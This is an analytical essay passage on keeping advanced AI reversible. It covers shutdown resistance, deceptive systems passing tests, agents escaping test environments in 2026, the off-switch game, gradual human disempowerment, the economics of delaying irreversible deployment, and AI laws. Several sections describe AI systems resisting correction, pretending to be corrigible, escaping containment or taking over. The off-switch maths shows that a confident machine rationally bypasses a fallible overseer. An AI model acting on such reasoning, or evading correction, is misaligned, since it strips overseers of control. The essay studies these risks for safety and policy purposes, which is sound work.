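Shu and Wei recommend that AI systems should never be able to carry out irreversible decisions by themselves, control critical resources directly, or expand their own powers without outside approval. Their theorem that people would then stay in charge follows almost directly from the assumption that the limits hold. They also expect competition to weaken the limits, because waiting for a person to approve each decision takes time and money. Still, the recommendation is sensible, and it applies to specialised systems, such as the software that balances a power grid, as much as to general ones.

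### Stopping a system that resists

All these tasks become harder if the system works against the people trying to correct it. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Live Science's article similarly suggests that, because AI depends on electricity, chips, cooling and networks, people could in most scenarios stop a hostile system by interrupting one of them. The article adds that an intelligent system would know how much it depended on people and would have good reason not to destroy its own supplies.

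This is a good answer to the idea that a superintelligence would be invulnerable from the start. It works best when the system runs in one known data centre whose owner wants to stop it. It works less well if the system has copied itself to other countries, or if the same data centre serves hospitals and banks. People also have to realise that something is wrong, which a capable system might prevent. Depending on people for electricity gives a system a reason to keep the power stations running, but not to leave people in charge of them.

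The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so a robot with almost any task has some reason to avoid being switched off. This is the usual reply to researchers who have doubted that an AI would resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to want to survive. The argument applies only to systems that pursue goals and whose model of the world includes the fact that people can switch them off. It doesn't apply to a chess engine, which pursues a goal but has no information about the computer it runs on.

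### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will get only one chance with a system that can prevent its own correction, whether by hiding its faults or by overpowering people. People can learn from failures only until a system gains that ability, so the first system to gain it must already be safe. Tests beforehand cannot establish that it is safe, because every system that people have tested was either too weak to prevent correction or in no position to try, and may have behaved well only for that reason.

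They compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on Earth, but they can't retrieve it after launch, and conditions in space differ from those in any laboratory. They can send corrections by radio, but only while the radio works. In 1982 controllers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars, accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna at Earth, and never regained contact.

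Passing a test may reveal little about whether a system really accepts correction. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a system is only pretending to. An honest system always passes their tests, and a pretender passes 90 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is pretending falls only from 50 to about 47 percent. If the engineers could instead look inside the network with a method that caught half of all pretenders, a pass would lower the chance to 33 percent. More tests of the first kind would not help much if a good pretender passed them all.

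In 2022, Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try but denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures, and says that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can build small models of how training goes wrong and study deception in systems too weak to do serious harm with it. He also doubts that there will be a sudden jump from weak systems to strong ones. Developers will keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, and by the time a system could overpower people, slightly weaker ones should already have been helping with safety research for a while.

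Christiano did not think this made success likely. Companies can sell useful products without solving the problem, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. In a comment on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky told Christiano he was nervous about whether anyone could test a related disagreement between them "before the mission-critical stage".

Christiano is right that needing to succeed the first time is different from having no practice. Surgeons have to get a new operation right on the first living patient, but they practise on models and cadavers beforehand. How much practice helps depends on how closely it resembles the real thing, and nobody can measure the resemblance for a system that does not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore show that a record of correcting weak systems isn't sufficient evidence of safety, but not that it is worthless.

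People can also influence when an AI system becomes able to stop them from correcting it, because this depends on the defences around the system as well as its own ability. A model that could escape from a careless company might be unable to escape from a careful one. Better security would therefore allow people to study more capable systems before any failure became impossible to undo.

Agents left their test environments several times in 2026 and caused what Christiano calls "very small-scale harms" before people contained them, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Failures of this size are therefore recoverable, and developers can now study real cases of agents exceeding their limits, which is the kind of practice Christiano hoped for. But containing these agents doesn't show that people could contain a system that expected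 a response and had prepared for it. In his lectures that November, which appear in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said that the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

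Christiano thinks that similar incidents with much more powerful systems could do irreversible harm. Mowshowitz suspects that many people don't believe this, and he lists several ways such an incident might end well, such as the agents stopping once they get the test score they were after, or people noticing in time. Christiano has become more worried since 2022, mainly because AI has improved much faster than he expected. He now puts the chance of a takeover at something like 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He calls this a subjective opinion and says nobody has a model that could produce a reliable number. His view of how much time remains for practice has changed most, so he wants developers to slow down.

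### Why a machine might keep its off switch

The first critical try would be less frightening if the system had a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation in which it would, assuming that the machine's goal is to do what is best for a person but that it is unsure what that is. Soares and others had earlier tried to make a machine indifferent to being switched off.

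The machine can take an action whose value to the person is *U*, which is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The machine has only a probability for each possible value of *U*. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action to the person and waiting. A rational person who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the machine off if *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by 0.

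Without deferring, the machine can get at most max(E[*U*], 0), so

gain from deferring = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, which is 6 more than the better of the other two options. The machine does better by deferring because the person has information that the machine lacks.

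The machine gains nothing by deferring if it is certain about *U*. If *U* is definitely +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, because the person would always agree. If the person might press the switch by mistake, deferring is worse than acting.

People make mistakes, so suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the value of *U*. In the example, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43 percent. If the machine is more confident that *U* is positive, deferring is its best option only when the person makes far fewer mistakes. The table keeps the values +10 and −20 and changes only the probability the machine assigns to +10.

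| Probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | When the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | Person errs more than 43% of the time; machine switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | Person errs more than 18% of the time; machine acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | Person errs more than 2% of the time; machine acts without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Person errs at all; machine acts without asking |

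A machine that is 99 percent sure it is right will bypass a person who errs more than about once in fifty decisions. If its confidence is misplaced, it will bypass people when they most need the off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also consider a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they find that

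gain from deferring = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *s* measures how much more likely the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and *c* is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine gains more from deferring if it is very uncertain or the person is a good judge, and less if it is confident and the person often overrules it. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car is better than the child at deciding what to do. A superintelligence might well consider all of humanity as unfit to switch it off as the toddler is to switch off the car.

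A machine that is too uncertain about what people want is of little use to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats what people tell the machine as signals from which it estimates their preferences. It proves that, if people are only partly rational, the machine must be uncertain about those preferences to leave its off switch alone. The paper therefore warns against building AI on methods that do not account for their own uncertainty.

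The game gives designers something to aim for, but it assumes the hardest part, which is that the machine already wants what is best for people. Nobody knows how to make sure that a trained neural network does. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the machine's only way to learn about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues admit that if there were other ways, the machine might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A machine that had studied people for years might also become so certain of their wishes that it had no reason to ask. AlphaFold needs no incentive to keep its off switch, because it has no way to disable one.

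### Gradual dependence on AI

Kulveit and his colleagues describe how people could lose control of society even if no machine ever resisted them. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people earn money by working and spend it. Governments educate their citizens and give them some say partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even dictators need a population that will cooperate.

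If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that did not. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to replace, so those skills would start to disappear before AI was ready to take over. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer. In a mild version, people would remain comfortable but have little influence over what happened. In an extreme version, they would no longer be able to afford land, energy or food, because AI companies could outbid them.

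Each system in this scenario might be easy to switch off, but a company that did so would go bankrupt, and a country that did so would fall behind its rivals. Workers could not force a change by striking, because nobody would need their work. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", and they say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent it. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang also warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI, though in Kulveit's version there would be no single moment of handover.

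The mechanism is plausible, but it is less certain that its effects would be permanent. While voters still had political power, they could tax AI companies and share out the money. People who own shares or land also have influence without working. Kulveit and his colleagues think that economic power would eventually undermine such measures, but this depends on how soon people act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will go on improving without interruption while people lose influence. If institutions decayed badly enough, they might stop supplying the money, chips and electricity that AI needs. That could give people another chance, though probably after a great deal of suffering.

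Some people who hope to keep the arrival of advanced AI reversible would accept much of this change. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has proposed a slowdown that would spread power widely and keep "the whole thing reversible". Under this plan, only 8 percent of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If Kulveit and his colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, such an economy would be difficult to reverse, even if governments spread power carefully at the start.

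Comparing AI with earlier technology gives some support to the case for specialised systems. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that machines for weaving, washing or arithmetic took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. One specialised system would have the same limited effect as a loom or a calculator. But if companies built thousands of them and connected them as Drexler imagines, they might replace almost as many people as a general system would. Specialised tools would protect people's influence only if people still did much of the important work, and a rule limiting each system to one task would not ensure that.

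## How much weight irreversibility should carry in the decision

People often make irreversible choices, such as having children, felling old forests and agreeing to surgery, so the fact that nobody could withdraw a superintelligence does not by itself show that people should not build one. In economists' theory of irreversible choices, how much weight irreversibility should carry depends heavily on what people expect to learn by waiting.

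### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that somebody wants to develop. Building on it now would bring a profit, but nobody could restore the wilderness afterwards, and nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. If people will know more later, preserving the land has a benefit that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out, because they can still use what they learn to decide whether to build. The French economist Claude Henry made much the same argument independently that year, and both arguments hold even if people don't dislike risk.

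Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the idea to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, in which a company may do better to postpone even a profitable factory until it knows more about demand.

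The argument for waiting is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. It may fail when people can choose how much to commit, and *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does fail if they are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 10 units in each of two periods if it is safe, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe. If people can withdraw it, an unsafe system costs 20 units in all. Deploying it now is worth

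0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18

If they can't withdraw it, an unsafe system costs 1,000 units, and deploying it now is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31

Suppose people could wait one period, find out whether the system is safe, and deploy it only if it is. They would lose the first period's benefits but avoid the harm, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. They should therefore deploy the reversible system at once and wait before deploying the irreversible one.

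The probability at which the answer changes is easy to find. If the chance that the system is unsafe is *p*, deploying the irreversible system now is worth 20(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*). Deploying now is better only if

10(1 − *p*) > 1,000*p*

which means that *p* has to be below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. For the reversible system, the same calculation gives one third.

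At a risk of 1.5 percent, deploying the irreversible system now has an expected value of 4.7 units, which is better than never deploying it but less than half the 9.85 units expected from waiting. A positive expected value is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible action if better information is on its way.

Irreversibility matters more when the possible loss is larger. The 1 percent limit depends on the made-up loss of 1,000 units, which equals the benefits of a hundred periods. If the loss were a million units, the limit would be about 0.001 percent, and even Dean Ball's improvised estimate of a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe would be too high. But if an unsafe system that nobody could withdraw did only 20 units of harm per period, irreversibility would hardly matter, because deploying that system now would be worth 17 units, almost as much as deploying the reversible one.

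### If people can learn only by deploying

The example assumes that people learn the truth while they wait. If only deployment can reveal it, they will know no more in the second period. Deploying in that period would be worth 9.5 − 50, or −40.5, so they still should not deploy, and waiting is worth nothing. Deploying now is still worth −31, so at a 5 percent risk the best choice is never to deploy. But deploying now becomes worthwhile at any risk below about 2 percent, twice the earlier limit. Between 1 and 2 percent, two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether to deploy now or wait, because one expects to learn something by waiting and the other does not.

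Much of the dispute over gradual development is about how much developers can learn by waiting. Supporters of iterative deployment think developers learn mostly from use. They also propose an alternative to waiting or full release, which is to release a weaker system that can be withdrawn. Suppose a design has a 95% chance of being safe, and a trial version yields 2 units in the first period if it is safe, loses 5 if it isn't, and reveals which is true. If a safe design then yields another 10 units, the trial is worth 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 5, or 11.15, which is better than waiting.

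The trial has to be very informative, though. Suppose it exposes a share *d* of unsafe designs and the rest pass. To justify irreversible deployment in the second period, the odds that a design which passed is unsafe have to be below 10 to 1,000:

0.05(1 − *d*) / 0.95 < 0.01

So the trial has to expose more than 81 percent of unsafe designs, which is hard if some of them can deceive the testers.

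Option value also gives little support to a permanent ban, since there is no reason to keep a choice open if nobody will ever make it. It is a better argument for the conditional bans of Aguirre and Tegmark.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the problem to a whole economy over many years. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if one does happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. The damage in each sector that keeps using the new technology is between one and five times that sector's output.

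Each year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. After *t* years, the chance that one is still to come is

0.2e^(−*t*/20) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−*t*/20))

or about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous sectors switch first and the others follow as confidence grows, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60.

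Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its abilities, and most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of them. In sectors where the potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

Private companies will adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, with higher taxes in sectors where switching back would be harder, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Such rules would restrict where people use a general system without forbidding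 it. They would do little against a system that could escape from a harmless sector and do damage everywhere.

The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed however few sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that many misuses become apparent before a technology is widespread, but they say that experiments in a few sectors might be worthwhile if the assumption is wrong. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that regulators learn about harms from real use. He finds that faster adoption is then generally better, because problems come to light sooner, and that the case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. He also warns that legal uncertainty can discourage useful inventions. For instance, patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

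The two results are compatible. Most uses of a chatbot are reversible, and people learn from them, so Gans's reasoning applies to those uses. It offers much less support for releasing a system that nobody could withdraw, because regulators can react to a harm only if they are still able to act.

### The cost of delay

Acemoglu and Lensman's model represents the whole population as a single household that lives for ever, so the only loss from delay is some output. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Yampolskiy and others have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

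He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If launching it at once would kill everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. The figure depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33 percent.

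People can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom next assumes that this work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. In that case, people who want to live as long as possible on average should launch once

risk of catastrophe = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is how fast the risk is falling. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. After that, the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the gain in safety. The table gives the best delay in this version of his model.

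| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if safety work is very slow, and people don't have to wait long if it is very fast. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, dislike risk, or expect a better life after the launch. Some of these change the numbers considerably, but the best delay is usually still short unless the initial risk is high.

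In his most detailed version of the argument, researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they have a finished AGI to study, so the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. This assumes the finished system is harmless until it is deployed. If it could escape during the pause, there would be less reason to build it quickly.

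Bostrom's formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using 0.75 percent makes the best delay about 11 years instead of 8 months. If the risk halves each year, the best delay rises only from 2.6 to 4.4 years. Bostrom is right that delay causes a large and irreversible loss, but the corrected death rate weakens his argument that the best delay is short.

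### If specialised systems supply some of the cures

People would also have less reason to hurry if specialised systems were already saving lives. If these systems halved the death rate before anyone launched a superintelligence, and the risk still fell by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk reaches 10 percent instead of 19 percent. The best delay would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years with a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 9.4 years to 15.3 years with a starting risk of 50 percent.

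Bostrom models an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible, but before anyone deploys it. If that happened today and the starting risk were 50 percent, the best pause in his detailed model would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. It would be almost 15 years if people discounted the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. Bostrom also says that if people were confident that ageing would soon do 90 percent less damage, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to live that long.

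He doubts that pre-AGI systems will reduce deaths so quickly, because trials are slow and new treatments take years to reach most of the world. But the same delays would affect a superintelligence's cures, and in his model the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds.

Yampolskiy's argument would be stronger if he claimed that specialised systems can provide enough of the benefits of general superintelligence to make waiting for it less harmful, rather than all of them. However, specialised systems could make waiting more dangerous. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons and swarms of autonomous drones, and in his model a higher death rate shortens the optimal pause. The case for building specialised systems first is therefore strongest for those that save lives without making it easier to kill people.

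### Whose losses count

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and mainly how long and how well they live. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

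The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angrier in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for a thousand years of life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

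Bostrom replied in the discussion that he was working out what one moral view implies, which isn't the view he would endorse all things considered. He pointed out that governments don't give much weight to people in the distant future either. One of his defenders cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not see extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

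Bostrom's earlier work supports the opposite conclusion. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Even then, the acceptable risk is not zero, because humanity might die out from another cause while it waits. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two dangers against each other, and he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take larger risks, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to whoever owns the system.

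Häggström is right that people's own wishes should count, and most people care whether anyone lives after them. Bostrom's averages also leave out a difference between deaths during a delay and extinction. Someone who dies during a delay loses everything, but the survivors can still launch the system the following year, whereas nobody can make another choice if the launch kills everyone. Even so, 62 million deaths a year is not a small loss, and people who are old or ill have good reason to want a shorter delay than people who are young and healthy.

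### A usable rule of precaution

Governments often justify delay with the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

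In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market prevents its side effects, but some patients may die without it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. If Bostrom's hopes for medicine are at all realistic, a strict principle would forbid building a superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and also forbid not building one, because people would die of diseases it could have cured. Tegmark's demand for absolute certainty has the same problem.

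Sunstein supports some precaution, including special measures against catastrophes. In a 2006 article, he used option value to explain why people should pay something to avoid irreversible harm. But he thought "irreversible" was too loose a word to base a rule on, since almost every loss, including a wasted afternoon, is irreversible in some sense.

A usable rule has to weigh the irreversible losses from launching against those from waiting. If people count only the lives of those alive now, and assume that a launch would otherwise save everyone who dies in the meantime, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. A smaller reduction would be enough if future generations count, or if specialised systems could save some of those lives anyway. The rule also has to set a level of risk that people will accept, because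 no developer can show that the risk is zero. It should apply only to systems that could do enormous and permanent harm, which would include a superintelligence and perhaps a few biological tools, but not AlphaFold.

Waiting must also produce information, so a ban that also stopped safety research would give up the main benefit of delay. Bostrom warns that a pause could also come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work into secret military programmes, or allow cheap computing power to build up so that AI improves explosively when the pause ends.

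He also fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one. At each launch date, people might find the immediate danger more vivid than the distant benefits and postpone the launch again. Delay would then no longer keep the choice open, so a rule that relies on option value should state in advance what evidence would end the delay.

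## How laws and treaty proposals draw the line

A government that wanted to delay superintelligence and keep AlphaFold would have to define the difference in terms that a company can check before it starts training. Existing laws separate general models from specialised ones, but they impose only duties such as testing and disclosure. Proposed bans rely heavily on computing power, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to what a model can do. Laws and proposals both measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

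### Laws and orders since 2023

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company sells it. A company can't easily tell from this definition whether its model counts, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives the model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does.

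The threshold is roughly the amount of computation developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. An earlier draft suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to regulate.

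The test is only a starting point. The guidelines describe models for chess, weather forecasting, transcribing speech and sharpening images, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. None of them counts as general-purpose if it can do only its one task. The chess and weather models fail the test anyway because they don't produce language. The transcription model passes because it produces text, but the Commission would still exclude it for having only one skill. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is good at many things.

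*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that "significant generality" remains undefined, which leaves companies to assess their own models closely. The criticism is fair, though the guidelines' examples settle the easy cases. The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

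The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than its training computation suggests, and the Commission can also apply these rules to models below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

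California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models that are both general and very large. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law counts a model as a foundation model if it learned from broad data, its developer designed it for "generality of output", and people can adapt it to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of frontier models must publish safety information and report incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law singles out companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

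Under this definition, a chess program would never be a frontier model, however much computing power it took. But a company that trained a model on most of the internet and sold it as a medical adviser might argue that it had not designed the model for generality. A definition based only on the training data and the model's abilities would be harder to dispute.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated one specialised field, biology, more strictly than general AI. Developers had to report a model to the government if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training used "primarily biological sequence data", according to the text quoted in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The threshold for biology was a thousand times lower because biological models can be dangerous even when they are much smaller than a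 leading chatbot.

Evo 2, the genome model that helped to design working viruses, shows the difference this made. A common estimate of training computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of training data

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twenty times the order's limit for biology but only about a fiftieth of its general limit. The first Evo model, which Brian Hie's team also used to design viruses, had 7 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion letters. That took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below both limits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2.

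### Definitions of superintelligence

None of these rules mentions superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a prohibition that Ball and Tegmark debated, in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed it. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and welcomes AI tools that improve health and prosperity.

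The condition about scientists concerns evidence and the condition about the public concerns consent, so one could be met without the other. Together they answer Häggström's complaint that developers are gambling with people who never agreed to it. They also specify what would end the prohibition, as a rule based on option value should. They don't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how large a majority of the public would be enough, which a short public statement can leave open but a law would have to settle.

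Polls suggest that the public does not currently consent to building superhuman AI, though the polls' sponsors all want stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement. It reported that 64 percent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe or controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64 percent includes supporters of both conditional and permanent bans, so it can't settle the disagreement between Tegmark and Yampolskiy.

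ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults in January 2025. About 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87 percent wanted a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 63 percent agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 percent disagreed and the rest did not know. As the sponsors report them, none of these questions required people to weigh a ban against medical treatments it might delay. Support might be lower in a poll that did.

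In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put a definition of superintelligence into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can enable software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
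- It can enable software to match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially enable software to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

This definition sets a much lower bar than the statement does. A system that only matched people in most fields could qualify, so the definition is closer to Aguirre's "full" AGI than to what most researchers call superintelligence. Lawyers could also argue at length over the words "potentially", "plausibly" and "easily". Some leading agents of 2026 might already qualify.

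No duty in the bill depends on the definition, so its vagueness matters less than it might. Anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. Releasing the system without taking part would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options.

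Another of the bill's definitions, "loss-of-control scenario", would cause trouble in a ban because it includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replied in English after a user had asked for French would count. Such a broad definition does little harm in a programme for collecting data. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance blog, calls the bill "an exciting step" with a handful of small issues. The U.S. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026.

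The word "superintelligence" has since come into use in diplomacy, but its meaning is no more precise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company can follow these rules on self-governance without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent. The accord appears to set no limit at which a company would have to stop.

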